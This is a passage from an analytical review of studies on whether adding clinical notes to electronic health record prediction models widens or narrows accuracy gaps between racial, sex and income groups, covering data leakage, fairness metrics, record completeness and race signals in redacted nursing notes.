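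How a model joined its inputs mattered more than whether it had notes. Hooman and colleagues also trained a version that placed the vectors end to end and learned a weight for each number in them. It used the same three sources as the averaged model, and its equalized odds gap for death was 15.53 percent, compared with 4.25 percent for the full FAME model. Adding notes and demographic fields to the structured data changed the gap by only 1.71 points. Each figure is an average over five runs, with no range given, and the test data probably contained only about nine deaths among self-paying patients, so a change that small could be chance.

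### Near-perfect accuracy can make a model look fair

FAME's results for long stays are the most striking in the paper. Using only the first 24 hours of data, the model ranked patients almost perfectly, with an AUROC and AUPRC of 1.00. Disparities between groups were also small, with an EDDI of 0.02 percent and an equalized odds gap of 0.06 percent.

The FAME paper's almost perfect result for predicting length of stay is very hard to believe, because how long a patient stays depends on complications, treatment decisions and free beds over the following days. Yu and colleagues reached 0.853 when predicting stays of more than three days using data from the same length of time. The FAME paper defines the outcome as a stay of at least seven days in one passage and more than three days in another, but neither should be that predictable.

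The notes are the likely source of the problem, since structured data alone gave an AUROC of 0.76 and notes alone gave 0.96. If the model received some notes written after the first day, it would have had more text for patients with long stays, and the later notes would have described events that only those patients experienced. Alternatively, the researchers may have adjusted the text encoder using patients who later appeared in the test data. It is unclear from the paper's description which of these happened, if either did.

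Predictions of death may have the same weakness, because one day of notes alone gave an AUPRC of 0.78, higher than two other studies achieved with two days of data. Chen and colleagues reached 0.489 from notes, though with an older text model. Ravichandran and colleagues reached 0.72 from notes and measurements with a newer encoder.

Leakage affects fairness measures as well as accuracy. A model that has access to the answer makes few errors in any group, so error rates can differ little between groups. The low disparities for notes in this study may therefore reflect leakage more than the effect of adding notes to a hospital's working model.

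### Adding inputs one at a time in emergency care

In *The Multimodal Paradox*, Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) added types of data one at a time and tracked the results for each patient group. They used two datasets of emergency visits derived from MIMIC. In MIMIC-Eye, the model predicted whether the patient would be admitted to hospital or sent home, and in the other dataset, whether the patient would need intensive care within 24 hours.

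Their evidence about clinical notes is indirect, because software generated most of the text. Templates turned vital signs, drug lists and codes into sentences. One model generated a report for each chest X-ray, and another generated a description of each electrocardiogram (ECG). A language model then encoded all the text. The generated sentences can include the facts in a measurement, but not a nurse's remark or a physician's suspicion.

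Accuracy rose in both datasets as Sampath and colleagues added inputs. In MIMIC-Eye, the rate of predicted admissions fell and the gap between White and non-White patients widened. True positive rates dropped at first, then recovered when the researchers added diagnosis codes and arrival information. In the intensive care dataset, the rate of positive predictions and the true positive rate both rose in each group, which the researchers interpret as an improvement in fairness.

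Rising rates in both groups are good news for patients who need intensive care, but they do not show that the groups have become more equal. The results for individual inputs in the same dataset make this clear:

| Input | Positive predictions, White | Positive predictions, non-White | True positive rate, White | True positive rate, non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 6.3% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
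| Vital signs | 45.0% | 29.7% | 69.4% | 56.5% |

The model with vital signs detected far more of the patients who needed intensive care in both groups, but the gap between the groups' detection rates was 12.9 percentage points instead of 2.2, a nearly sixfold increase. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one was slightly better, at 0.81 compared with 0.79, so a researcher who measured fairness by ratios, as Yu and colleagues did, would report a small improvement. The model with vital signs also made about seven times as many positive predictions, so part of the increase in both detection rates comes from predicting intensive care more often.

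MIMIC-Eye provides a more extreme example. A model that used only the generated X-ray reports predicted admission for almost every patient, so its positive prediction rates and true positive rates were nearly identical across race and sex. It met demographic parity almost exactly, but its AUROC was 0.513, barely better than guessing.

Sampath and colleagues also removed inputs at random when the trained model made its predictions, as might happen if nobody had yet written the note. They report that accuracy and fairness both declined even when few inputs were missing. Here too they describe the rates within each group, so the lower rates are clearer evidence of worse predictions than of a wider gap between groups. Random removal affects every group equally on average, but in a hospital where one group's notes more often arrive late or not at all, the loss would fall mainly on that group.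 Chen and colleagues' study cannot address this risk because it excluded patients without notes.

A year earlier, the same research group had found no severe differences between groups defined by both race and sex in MIMIC-IV's emergency records (Sampath, Mohammad and Ramachandranpillai, 2024, *Fairness at Every Intersection*). They created a deliberately biased sample to test their correction method. Disparities in that sample are useful for testing the method but don't show how large the gaps are among the hospital's patients.

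### Suicide risk, substance misuse and emergency triage

Outside intensive care, the study closest to a direct comparison is *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). It covered 197,581 US veterans, of whom 561 died by suicide within 180 days of leaving a psychiatric ward. Software searched their notes for eleven topics, including isolation, housing problems, violence and pain, and recorded whether each was current, past, absent or unknown. The models received these labels rather than the notes themselves.

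These topics from the notes improved accuracy slightly. The stronger of the two models, a neural network called TransformEHR, had an AUROC of 0.629 with administrative codes, demographic fields and coded social factors. Adding the topics raised it to 0.640.

For men and women separately, Yang and colleagues compared models with and without the whole set of social factors:

| Model | Men | Women | Gap |
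|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, without social factors | 0.566 | 0.494 | 0.072 |
| Ensemble, with social factors | 0.592 | 0.525 | 0.067 |
| TransformEHR, without social factors | 0.616 | 0.556 | 0.060 |
| TransformEHR, with social factors | 0.645 | 0.586 | 0.059 |

Adding social factors barely changed the AUROC gap between women and men, and the ensemble's predictions for women remained close to guessing. The researchers concluded that the factors made predictions fairer because the percentage improvement was larger for women, but women started from a lower AUROC, so the same absolute gain is a larger percentage. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the notes, because it adds coded and note-based factors together and the baseline appears to lack the demographic fields that the fuller models used.

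With the social factors added, TransformEHR's AUROC was 0.641 for White, 0.639 for Black and 0.629 for Asian patients. Yang and colleagues found no significant differences between the pairs of groups they tested, but Asian veterans made up about 1 percent of the cohort, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference involving them.

Another study of veterans suggests that notes may help most where the structured record is sparse. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) matched each patient who died by suicide with patients who were alive, attended the same facility and had the same risk score from structured data. Because matched patients had the same score, any AUROC above 0.5 came from the notes. The AUROC was 0.61 for patients with high-risk scores, 0.66 for moderate risk and 0.69 for low risk. The low-risk patients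 who died had an average of nine notes in the period studied, compared with 38 for those at high risk.

The main results do not report accuracy separately by race or sex, and the low-risk group is not a demographic one. Race may still have affected these results. Black patients made up 5.4 percent of those who died and 11.7 percent of the matched patients, so at the same structured score Black veterans were less likely than other veterans to die by suicide. A text model could therefore improve its AUROC partly by picking up signs of race in the notes. The overall AUROC does not show how much of an improvement came from this and how much came from new information about a patient's state of mind.

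Researchers have audited substance misuse screening tools more directly by race, but these tools use only notes, so the audits cannot show how adding notes to a structured model affects disparities. *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) compared missed cases among Black, Hispanic, White and other patients, first in 1,000 records and then in 53,974 from another dataset, across two health systems. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, describes the result as a systematic disadvantage for racial subgroups and reports that such evaluations remain uncommon.

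Whether a tool shows a disparity can depend on which errors researchers count. In *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, a broader screening tool had similar rates of missed cases and false positives for Black and White patients. Yet 29 percent of the positive results for Black patients were wrong, compared with 22 percent for White patients. Both findings can hold if recorded substance misuse was less common among the Black patients. The tool would be roughly fair under equalized odds, but a Black patient with a positive result would still be more likely than a White patient with one to face an unnecessary conversation about drugs or alcohol.

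Studies of emergency triage have large datasets and show clear gains from text, but they provide little evidence about demographic groups. *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission* (Konieczka, Żukowska-Karolak and Kłosiewicz, 2026) tested a model on 40,433 visits in Poznań, Poland. Adding the triage nurse's description raised the AUROC for admission from 0.763 to 0.835. Staff had recorded a pulse in fewer than half of these visits, so the description was added to a sparse structured record. The paper's main text reports subgroup results by urgency and admission status, but not by sex or age.

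*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (Brann, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) had better data for a comparison by race, because Black patients accounted for about half of its 1,059,386 visits. A model that combined triage notes with vital signs reached an AUROC of 0.94, with similar results at all four hospitals. Black patients made up about three quarters of visits at one hospital and a fifth at another, so the similar results are somewhat reassuring, but they don't rule out a gap between Black and White patients within each hospital.

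### Why the findings differ

| Study | Text added | Outcome | Accuracy | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Clinical notes | Lipid disorders | Higher | Largest gap in true positive rate by race about the same |
| Yu and colleagues | Radiology reports | Death in hospital | AUROC 0.878 to 0.894 | Ratios of alert and error rates stable |
| Hooman and colleagues | Nursing, physician and radiology notes, plus demographic fields | Death | AUROC 0.83 to 0.93 | EDDI 2.08% to 1.39%; equalized odds gap 5.20% to 6.91% |
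| Sampath and colleagues, MIMIC-Eye | Mostly generated text | Hospital admission | Higher | Racial gap in predicted admissions wider |
| Sampath and colleagues, second dataset | Mostly generated text | Intensive care within 24 hours | Higher | Rates rose in both racial groups; change in gap not stated |
| Yang and colleagues, TransformEHR | Topics from notes, plus coded social factors | Suicide | AUROC 0.611 to 0.640 | AUROC gap between men and women 0.060 to 0.059 |

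Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. A ratio can improve while a difference grows, and EDDI can fall while the equalized odds gap rises. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared four ways of modelling clinical text. In MIMIC-IV, the demographic parity differences between women and men never exceeded 0.04, but the equalized odds differences were between 0.10 and 0.20, so a study that tested only demographic parity would have found almost no disparity. Which sex was at a disadvantage also depended on the method, as three methods disadvantaged men and the fourth favoured them.

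The word "notes" also covers very different inputs. Yu and colleagues found stable disparities with radiology reports, while the results for bedside notes and generated text were less settled. None of these studies compared radiology reports with bedside notes on the same patients and outcome, so they don't establish whether bedside notes are riskier. The topics that Yang and colleagues extracted are narrower still. Reducing a note to "housing problem, current" removes most of the author's wording, so that wording has much less opportunity to affect the prediction.

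Admission, intensive care and length of stay depend partly on decisions by the staff who wrote the notes, whereas death depends mostly on the patient's condition. Konieczka and colleagues point out that admission at their hospital also reflected free beds, referral arrangements and clinicians' habits. When a note contains the reasoning behind a decision, a model can predict that decision accurately for every group. Its error rates may then look equal across groups despite label bias, for instance if clinicians admitted one group less readily than another with the same illness.

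Finally, the studies divide patients differently. Sampath and colleagues placed all non-White patients in one group, which makes the rates more stable but would hide a loss for Asian patients if a gain for Black patients offset it. Chen and colleagues kept five groups and compared the extremes, but the smallest groups are the most likely to be at an extreme by chance. Even large cohorts can contain few relevant events. Women made up 8 percent of the veterans' cohort, so if they died at the same rate as men, they would account for only about 50 of the 629 hospital stays followed by a suicide. Yang and colleagues give confidence intervals for the improvement within each sex but not for the change in the gap between them. With so few deaths, the interval for that change would be wide enough to include an increase in the gap.

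## How notes can fill gaps in the structured record

The main argument that notes make predictions fairer is that they can help make up for unequal access to care. Patients who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses, tests and prescriptions on file, so a model that uses only the structured record has less information about them. Their clinicians may have recorded the missing symptoms, history and social circumstances in notes. If so, adding notes should help most for patients with the least structured data, and gaps in accuracy between groups should shrink.

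There is good evidence that notes contain facts missing from the codes. The evidence is mixed on whether disadvantaged groups have less complete records, and very little research has examined whether notes fill the gaps equally well for every group.

### Whose records are incomplete

In a single-site US study of children with asthma, asthma severity was missing from the training data for 9 of 22 poorer children (41 percent) and 24 of 102 others (24 percent). Smoking status was missing for 73 and 38 percent, but the two groups were about equally likely to have no routine check-up on record. Razzano (2026), who reviewed this and 16 other US studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, reports the 41 and 24 percent as the shares of children with missing health records, but those figures cover only asthma severity.

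The asthma model also made more errors for poorer children. The average of its false positive and false negative rates was 35 percent higher for them, although the test data included only 15 such children. Missing data on asthma severity can't have caused those errors directly, because the model did not use severity. It used previous attacks, symptoms, hospital visits and two kinds of medication. Gaps in those records may have contributed to the errors, but the study did not count the gaps.

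A much larger study found the opposite of what the argument predicts, at least for race. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, studied 24,043 patients with type 2 diabetes in a research network centred on Florida. They compared each patient's health record with insurance claims, which also cover visits outside the network, and calculated

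continuity = ½ × (outpatient visits on record / outpatient visits in claims + hospital stays on record / hospital stays in claims)

A patient with one of ten outpatient visits and one of two hospital stays on record would score 30 percent. The researchers counted a score of 20 percent or more as high continuity, and the table gives the share of each group that reached it.

| | All patients | Medicaid | Medicare |
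|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5% | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| Black | 34.5% | 42.0% | 15.5% |
| Hispanic | 39.1% | 49.6% | 13.3% |

Black and Hispanic patients were more likely than White patients to have high continuity. Huang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the data include Medicaid claims. Differences in insurance account for about half of the 15-point gap between Black and White patients, since 27 percent of Black patients would have high continuity if they had White patients' rates within each type of insurance. The paper nonetheless describes patients with incomplete records as predominantly from racial and ethnic minorities, although 64 percent of the low-continuity patients in its data were White.

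However, continuity measures the share of a patient's care that appears in the network's files, not the amount of information in the record. A patient who rarely sees a doctor, but always sees one inside the network, can have a high score and an almost empty record. The study therefore doesn't rule out that poor access to care leaves some groups with thinner records.

The study shows that the completeness of records affects accuracy. A model trained on patients with high continuity had an AUROC of 0.901 for similar patients and 0.569 for patients with low continuity. Much of that drop came from training only on high-continuity patients, since a model trained on everyone reached 0.860 for the high-continuity group and 0.788 for the low-continuity group. But that model still gave false alarms to 19 percent of Black and 17 percent of Hispanic patients without diabetes, compared with 7 percent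 of White patients. Low continuity can't be the main cause of this disparity, because it was most common among White patients.

Models do not always perform worse for disadvantaged groups. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* reports that models of childhood obesity were slightly more accurate for Black patients and Medicaid members than for the whole population.

### What clinicians write but do not code

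Whether notes can fill a gap depends on how it arose. If a patient described a symptom and nobody coded it, the note may still contain it. If another hospital treated the patient, the note may include what the patient remembers of the treatment. If nobody asked the question or ordered the test, the information will usually be missing from the note too. Patients who never reach a doctor have no notes, so notes cannot fill the gaps caused by the most severe lack of access.

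Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025) point out in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* that structured records rarely capture symptoms, which clinicians usually describe in the note's history of the present illness. Diagnoses can also go uncoded. In earlier work, the asthma researchers found that diagnosis codes identified only 31 percent of children who met the criteria for asthma, while software that searched the notes identified 81 percent.

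The gap between notes and structured records is widest for social circumstances such as housing, work and income. Researchers at Nantes University Hospital in France trained a language model to find 13 kinds of social information in notes. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* reports that the model found at least one kind for 95.8 percent of patients, whereas diagnosis codes recorded one for 2.8 percent. The share with useful information about hardship must be lower than 95.8 percent, because the 13 kinds include marital status, tobacco and alcohol, and a patient whose notes recorded only that they were married would count.

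US records have similar gaps. *Large-scale identification of social and behavioral determinants of health from clinical notes* found that only 17 of 44 possible codes for social circumstances were used in MIMIC-III, and only five categories applied to six or more patients. A model trained on those codes could learn almost nothing about homelessness or unemployment. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) also say in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* that this information is more commonly found in notes.

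These comparisons show that notes contain facts missing from the codes. The fairness argument also depends on notes adding more of these facts for groups with thinner structured records, which the comparisons don't show.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain how missing information creates a disparity that no change of algorithm can remove without making someone's predictions worse. They split a group's expected error rate into three parts:

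error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a

- Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features.
- Bias (B) is the error that arises because the model typically differs from that best predictor, for instance because it fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.
- Variance (V) is the error that arises because a different sample of training patients would have produced different predictions.

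For yes-or-no predictions, the formula weights noise and variance, because an unstable model is sometimes right by accident. The disparity between two groups is then

disparity = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more training patients can reduce variance, but noise falls only when the model receives new information. The best possible predictor has no bias or variance, so its disparity is the difference in noise between the two groups, |N₀ − N₁|. If the groups differ in noise, developers can equalize their errors only by adding information or by using a less accurate predictor.

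Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 patients, all with identical structured records, and that 10 patients die in group A and 30 in group B. The best prediction from these records is that everyone survives, which is wrong for every patient who dies. A better algorithm can't help, because nothing in the records distinguishes the patients who die from those who live. Now suppose that adding notes lets the model correctly predict 5 of the deaths in group A and 20 of those in group B, with no false alarms. Errors fall from 10 to 5 in group A and from 30 to 10 in group B, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 to 5.

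If the notes had identified 8 deaths in group A and only 5 in group B, the errors would have been 2 and 25, and the gap would have grown to 23. New features can reduce the noise in one group's overall error rate more than in the other's, but they cannot increase it in either group, because the best predictor does not have to use them. Adding thousands of word counts can also increase variance, especially for a group with few training patients.

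Chen, Johansson and Sontag first tested their method on census data, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40 percent, which suggests that much of the original gap was due to variance. They estimated that about four percentage points of the gap would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

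One study used the words in the first 48 hours of clinical notes to predict death in hospital for 25,879 adult patients in MIMIC-III. The AUROC was 0.81. Error rates differed significantly among five ethnic groups and were lowest for Hispanic patients. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates but similar death rates (10.3 and 10.9 percent), so the frequency of death does not explain the difference. Some gaps between groups narrowed as the training set grew.

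The researchers then grouped patients by the topics in their notes to find where additional information might help. Error rates across ethnic groups ranged from 12 to 30 percent among cancer patients and from 5 to 20 percent among heart patients. The extremes may partly reflect chance, since each test set included only about 114 Asian patients, and far fewer with cancer. The researchers averaged results over 50 random splits, but this does not remove the problem because the splits reuse the same patients.

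This experiment shows how to look for disparities that new variables might reduce. It does not show that notes reduce them, because the model used notes alone, without a structured record. If anything, it shows that a model with notes for every patient can still make many more errors in some groups than in others.

### When filling the gaps narrows a disparity

The effect of notes depends on how many cases each group's codes miss and how many of those cases its notes mention. Let c be the share of patients with a condition whose structured record includes it, and m the share of the uncoded cases that notes mention. Together the two sources identify

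d = c + (1 − c) × m

The table works this out for two groups in three situations.

| | Coded | Uncoded cases mentioned in notes | Identified with notes | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mentions: group A | 90% | 80% | 98% | | |
| Equal mentions: group B | 60% | 80% | 92% | 30 | 6 |
| Few mentions in B: group A | 90% | 80% | 98% | | |
| Few mentions in B: group B | 60% | 30% | 72% | 30 | 26 |
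| Similar coding: group A | 70% | 80% | 94% | | |
| Similar coding: group B | 65% | 20% | 72% | 5 | 22 |

If notes mention the same share, m, of uncoded cases in both groups, the gap between the groups shrinks to (1 − m) times its old size. For example, if notes mention 80 percent of uncoded cases, one fifth of the gap remains. People who make the fairness argument usually assume that this share is the same in both groups.

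When notes mention different shares of the uncoded cases in the two groups, the gap shrinks only if group B gains more percentage points than group A (provided that B does not overtake A). If coding captures 90 percent of cases in group A and 60 percent in group B, and notes mention 80 percent of group A's uncoded cases, notes add 8 points in group A. Group B has 40 points of uncoded cases, so the gap narrows if its notes mention slightly more than 20 percent of them. If coding instead captures 70 and 65 percent, the same 80 percent share adds 24 points in group A, and group B's notes must mention about 69 percent of its uncoded cases to keep the gap from growing. Notes are therefore most likely to reduce a disparity when the structured records are very unequal and to create one when those records are already similar.

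Adding notes can narrow the absolute gap between groups but widen the relative one. If group B's notes mention 30 percent of its uncoded cases, the share of cases missed falls from 40 to 28 percent in group B, while it falls from 10 to 2 percent in group A. The gap narrows from 30 to 26 percentage points, but patients with the condition in group B go from being four times as likely to be missed as those in group A to fourteen times as likely.

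The asthma study provides one real comparison of coding rates. Among children in the training data who met the criteria for asthma, 4 of 34 poorer children and 11 of 112 others had no diagnosis code. Coding was therefore 88 percent complete for poorer children and 90 percent complete for the others, which is much closer to similar coding than to a 30-point gap. However, the numbers are small and cover one disease in one place.

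The example also counts only whether the condition appears somewhere in the record. A model may still give a correct mention little weight. Notes can also contain errors, such as a suspected diagnosis that later tests ruled out, which would add false alarms that the table does not show.

### Social circumstances as predictors

Notes might be expected to add the most on social circumstances, because codes capture these so poorly. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk*, combined many social factors into one score to predict whether a patient would enter hospital within a year. They studied 10,192 Florida patients with type 2 diabetes. Software extracted education, employment, financial problems, housing, food security, marital status and substance use from the notes. The researchers added insurance type from the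 structured record, along with 114 measures of the area around each patient's home, such as crime and access to food.

The social facts about individual patients predicted hospital admission much better than the area measures, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 to 0.62. Using both gave 0.72. Housing stability was the most important feature and insurance type the second, so the result doesn't depend on text alone. After the researchers adjusted for clinical and demographic differences, each one-decile increase in the score was still associated with 22 percent higher odds of admission. But they did not report the AUROC of a clinical model with and without the social facts, so the study does not show how much accuracy those facts would add.

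The same study illustrates the difference between noise and bias. Among patients who were later hospitalized, a linear model missed a larger share of Black and Hispanic patients than of White patients. A more flexible model based on decision trees was fairer. Both types of model could use the same social information, so at least part of the linear model's disparity came from its form rather than from missing information.

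In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without social information. The models predicted readmission or death within six months for two kinds of heart failure, one in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat and one in which it does not. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic regression.

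| Inputs | Normal pumping (1,417 patients) | Reduced pumping (4,790 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| Clinical data and social facts from notes | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| The same, plus county data | 0.603 | 0.641 |

Facts from notes slightly improved predictions for one disease and slightly worsened them for the other, and county data did the reverse. Yeh and colleagues describe the gains as small and give no confidence intervals. The smaller test set had only about 280 patients, so chance could easily produce changes of this size. The county data also added 968 predictors, nearly as many as the roughly 990 training patients in the smaller group, which tends to produce high variance.

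The heart failure models still had disparities between groups. Among patients with normal heart pumping, the false negative rate was 22 percent lower for Black patients than for White patients. Among those with reduced pumping, it was 22 percent higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients. The main results don't include these comparisons for models without social information, so it's unclear from them whether adding it reduced the disparities.

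Patient records can be linked to community data without relying on what clinicians write, but community data describes places, not individual patients. In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) linked MIMIC-IV patients to three public databases by county and predicted death and readmission. The added data did not improve accuracy for patients overall, but it made the models better calibrated and fairer in some subgroups, with effects that varied by group and task.

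The overall result was weak partly because the study included only patients with Massachusetts addresses. The state has 14 counties, so even the largest database, with 1,327 measures, could do little more than sort patients into 14 groups in any given year. A homeless patient and a wealthy one from the same county received the same values. Yang, Kwak and colleagues note that most earlier studies also found no gain from community data, while studies that used facts about individuals generally reported better predictions. This favours notes, which describe individuals, although many of the successful studies examined one outcome in one group of patients.

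A problem missing from a note is harder to interpret than a missing county figure. In the diabetes study, the only values for financial problems were "has financial constraints" and "unknown", so patients with no money worries were recorded the same way as patients nobody had asked. If clinicians ask some groups about money more often than others, equally poor patients from different groups will receive different scores.

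### Whether software reads every group's notes equally well

A fact in a note helps only if the model can find it. Thakkar and colleagues tested three systems that extract symptoms from the notes of patients with long COVID. One used hand-written rules and a medical vocabulary, and the other two were language models the researchers had trained on similar notes. The table gives average recall, roughly the share of symptoms in the notes that each system found.

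| | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

All three systems found the fewest symptoms for Asian patients and the most for White patients. White patients were the majority in the training notes, which might explain the pattern for the language models but not for the rule-based system, which did not learn from those notes. Differences in symptoms or in clinicians' wording could be responsible. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the test notes came from about 150 patients, roughly 10 of them Asian and 30 Black, and the paper gives no confidence intervals by race.

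The systems sometimes missed plain statements. They overlooked a fever written as "38 °C" after the heading "Temp", and they took "Mild diarrhea today, kaopectate resolved" to mean that the patient had no diarrhea.

Notes help less when software misses more mentions in one group, even if clinicians mention conditions equally often in both. In the example with coding at 90 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B, notes mention 80 percent of the uncoded cases in each group. If the software finds 85 percent of those mentions in group A and 80 percent in group B, the record identifies 96.8 and 85.6 percent of cases. The gap is then about 11 points, compared with 6 if the software found every mention. Most of that increase would occur even if the software found 85 percent of mentions in both groups, which would leave a gap of 9.6 points. More of group B's cases appear only in notes, so the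 same rate of missed mentions leaves more of its cases unidentified.

Accuracy also varies by type of fact. The French language model was reliable for tobacco, alcohol, marital status and living conditions, but less so for housing, employment status, income and education. Housing was the strongest predictor in the Florida diabetes score, so software may be least reliable for some of the most predictive facts. Yeh and colleagues had no measurements of how accurately their software extracted social facts from their patients' notes, either overall or by group. In their data, a patient whose hardship the software missed would look the same as a patient without hardship.

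## How notes reveal a patient's race and other group membership

A note that supplies a missing fact about a patient may also reveal the patient's race, sex or income. Deleting words such as "Black" and "White" does little to prevent this, because models can still predict race fairly well from the remaining text. Structured records also contain signals of race, and it is unclear how much notes add.

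### Predicting race from redacted nursing notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (*Write It Like You See It*, 2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes and tested whether models could still identify the patients' race. They used 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III and 3,554,802 notes on 29,807 patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. The study included only patients recorded as Black or White because other groups were small. About 10 percent of the MIMIC patients and 20 percent of the Columbia patients were Black. Nearly all patients were adults or newborns in intensive care, and infants made up 20 percent of the MIMIC patients.

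The researchers trained a classifier to predict race from single words, then read through the most predictive words to decide what to remove. They deleted every word that could state a patient's race: "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". The Columbia notes still contained identifying details, so the researchers also deleted telephone area codes and the names of neighbourhoods and hospitals, such as Harlem and Brooklyn, from them.

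They then joined each patient's notes into one document, counted the words and trained three models: a logistic regression, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and an ensemble of the two. They tested the models on the 30 percent of patients held out from training and averaged the results over ten random splits. In MIMIC, the AUROC was 0.78 for the logistic regression, 0.81 for XGBoost and 0.83 for the ensemble. At Columbia, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.78. Adding pairs of neighbouring words made almost no difference, so these models relied mainly on the individual words nurses used. A fourth model, the language model SciBERT, read the MIMIC notes one at a time and performed worse than the ensemble.

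A classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 still mislabels many patients. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that mislabels 10 percent of White patients as Black would correctly detect about 53 percent of Black patients. Because Black patients are a small minority in MIMIC, only about 37 percent of the patients above that threshold would be Black. But even without identifying anyone's group, a risk model can score one group higher or lower on average if it gives weight to words that are somewhat more common in that group's notes.

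Race was predictable in every type of patient the researchers examined, with AUROCs above 0.7. Among the tenth of patients with the fewest other illnesses, the AUROC was 0.81 in MIMIC and 0.80 at Columbia, so differences in chronic disease cannot fully explain why race was predictable. Having more text did not make race easier to predict. The AUROC was lower at Columbia, which had about 119 notes per patient, than in MIMIC, which had about 24, perhaps partly because the researchers had removed place names from Columbia's notes.

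Adam and colleagues also removed the remaining words that best predicted race from the MIMIC notes. The ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.76 without the common words about skin, and to 0.73 without the 25 most predictive words for each race. A short list of words therefore accounts for much of the signal, but many weaker clues remain in the other words.

### The words that give race away

The table sorts some of the most predictive words from the two hospitals into four kinds. Not every word was a strong predictor at both.

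| Kind of word | More typical of Black patients' notes | More typical of White patients' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), ruddy, pale, rash |
| Family, language and religion | family members, baptist, bible | husband, spouse, russian, hebrew, kosher |
| Judgements of the patient | difficult, demanding | |

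Most of the illness words reflect real differences in how common diseases are. Sickle cell disease, for example, is much more common among Black Americans. Leaving out such words would remove medical facts from a risk model, and many of those facts also appear as diagnosis codes. The word "anxiety" is harder to interpret. Adam and colleagues found that it appeared more often in White patients' notes, and they cite research showing that clinicians underdiagnose anxiety disorders in Black patients. This underdiagnosis may explain part of the difference.

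The skin words reflect differences in appearance and possibly in care. "Mongolian" almost certainly refers to Mongolian spots, bluish birthmarks that are more common in babies with darker skin. It had the largest coefficient for Black patients in MIMIC, 1.00 compared with 0.15 for the next word, but it can help identify few patients other than infants. Redness and bruising can affect anyone, and in a patient who cannot move they may be signs of a pressure injury. They are harder to see on dark skin, which dermatology textbooks rarely show. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing these signs in Black patients, but the notes alone cannot establish this. A study would have to examine each patient's skin independently to distinguish missed injuries from injuries that did not occur.

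Words about family partly reflect who is married, so Adam and colleagues also compared only married women in MIMIC. Notes mentioned a husband for 64 percent of the White women and 50 percent of the Black women, and "family members" for 14 and 22 percent, respectively. Marriage rates cannot explain the whole difference. Nurses may have described relatives differently, or different relatives may have visited. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of text, and any given word is more likely to appear when a patient has more notes.

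The evidence for judgemental wording is weaker than the word list suggests. "Difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9 percent of Black patients and 24.9 percent of White patients in MIMIC, but it often described a task. "Difficult stick", meaning that a nurse had trouble getting a needle into a vein, appeared in the notes of 2.4 percent of Black patients and 1.1 percent of White patients. Adam and colleagues express concern that "very difficult" was more common for Black patients, by 1.1 percentage points. But the gap for "very difficult to" is 1.0 point, so most of the excess probably comes from phrases such as "very difficult to understand" rather than descriptions of a difficult person.

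"Demanding" is more clearly a judgement. At Columbia, it appeared in the notes of 1.2 percent of Black patients and 0.5 percent of White patients, but the word is too rare to contribute much to an AUROC of 0.78.

SciBERT also appeared to associate praise with White patients. In one example, Adam and colleagues took an excerpt about a visiting mother from a Black patient's note and added the words "Loving and caring, independent with cares", which changed the model's prediction of the patient's race from Black to White. They report that this happened in several cases, but not how often the prediction stayed the same.

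Other words reflect how a patient was admitted. "ER" (emergency room) was more typical of notes about Black patients at Columbia, and "OSH" (outside hospital, used for transfers) was more typical of notes about White patients in MIMIC. These differences may result from unequal access to care, but they don't reflect how nurses describe people. The structured record usually includes the route of admission too.

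### Whether physicians can tell

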